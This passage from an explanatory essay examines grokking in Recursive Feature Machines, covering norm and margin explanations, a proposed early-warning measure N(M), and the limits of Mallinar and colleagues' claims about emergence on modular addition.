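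An RFM does not train its weights by gradient descent, so the claim that gradient descent is unnecessary for grokking holds in that sense. The stronger claim that grokking can occur without any pressure toward small norms is much less certain. If N(M) falls relative to the size of M during the flat rounds, the RFM has something in common with networks trained with weight decay, and a broader version of the norm and efficiency explanations might cover both.

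Margin maximization would then belong to the same family. A training cell's margin is the gap between the score of the right answer and the highest wrong score. Morwani and colleagues (2024), among others, measure this gap relative to the size of the weights, because larger weights can widen it without improving the solution. An RFM gives every training cell a score of 1 for the right answer and 0 for the others, so its margin is 1 in every round. The margin relative to the size of the predictor can therefore grow only if the predictor's size falls. The kernel result does not contradict margin maximization, which could be tested using N(M).

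Computing N(M) requires only the training cells, not knowledge of the stripes or the finished model, so it might also give advance warning of generalization, which circulant deviation and AGOP alignment cannot. But N(M) might fall just as steadily on the symmetric training sets, where the machine never generalizes, and then it would be useless as a forecast.

### How far "emergence" reaches

In the title of their 2024 paper, Mallinar and colleagues use "emergence" not just for grokking but for any skill that appears suddenly once training time, data or model size passes some threshold. Their best evidence concerns training time. They accept that the threshold for data may not be real, and they do not vary model size, because a kernel machine corresponds to a neural network of infinite width. In debates about language models, emergence usually refers to comparisons between models of different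 sizes, which these experiments cannot provide.

The four arithmetic tasks are also less varied than they seem. Relabelling the numbers makes no difference to an RFM that starts from the identity matrix, so apart from the few cells that contain a zero, the main experiments cover only two addition tables, modulo 61 and modulo 60.

There is some evidence from other tasks. Boix-Adsera and colleagues used their update to train an RFM on lists of 50 signs, each list labeled by the parity of four of the signs. With 25,000 examples, it showed a sudden transition like those of neural networks. The earlier image experiment with a small star in the corner also produced a delay. In both experiments, the model had to find a few relevant coordinates among many irrelevant ones, and the researchers built the task so that ordinary similarity between inputs would mislead it.

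It is less clear how often such jumps occur on natural data. Liu and colleagues had to enlarge the starting weights to produce them on digits, text and molecules. Chou and colleagues re-examined the digit example and concluded that its delay was spurious. They found that the unusual training setup first made the representation worse, and that the late rise in test accuracy came from this damage and a badly adjusted readout. More broadly, Jeffares and Van Der Schaar (2025) argue in *Position* that there is little evidence that several well-known puzzles of deep learning, including grokking, appear in real applications.

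The symmetry of modular addition may also make it unusual. Tomàs and colleagues note that in most datasets, such relabellings don't link every pair of examples with the same answer, and that some datasets, such as images of handwritten digits, may have no meaningful symmetry of this kind. They suggest that this difference may help explain why researchers see grokking on these algebraic tasks.

Mallinar and colleagues conclude that sudden transitions are not "generally" a mirage. The flat test loss supports this for their own training runs, but two addition tables cannot show how common such transitions are.
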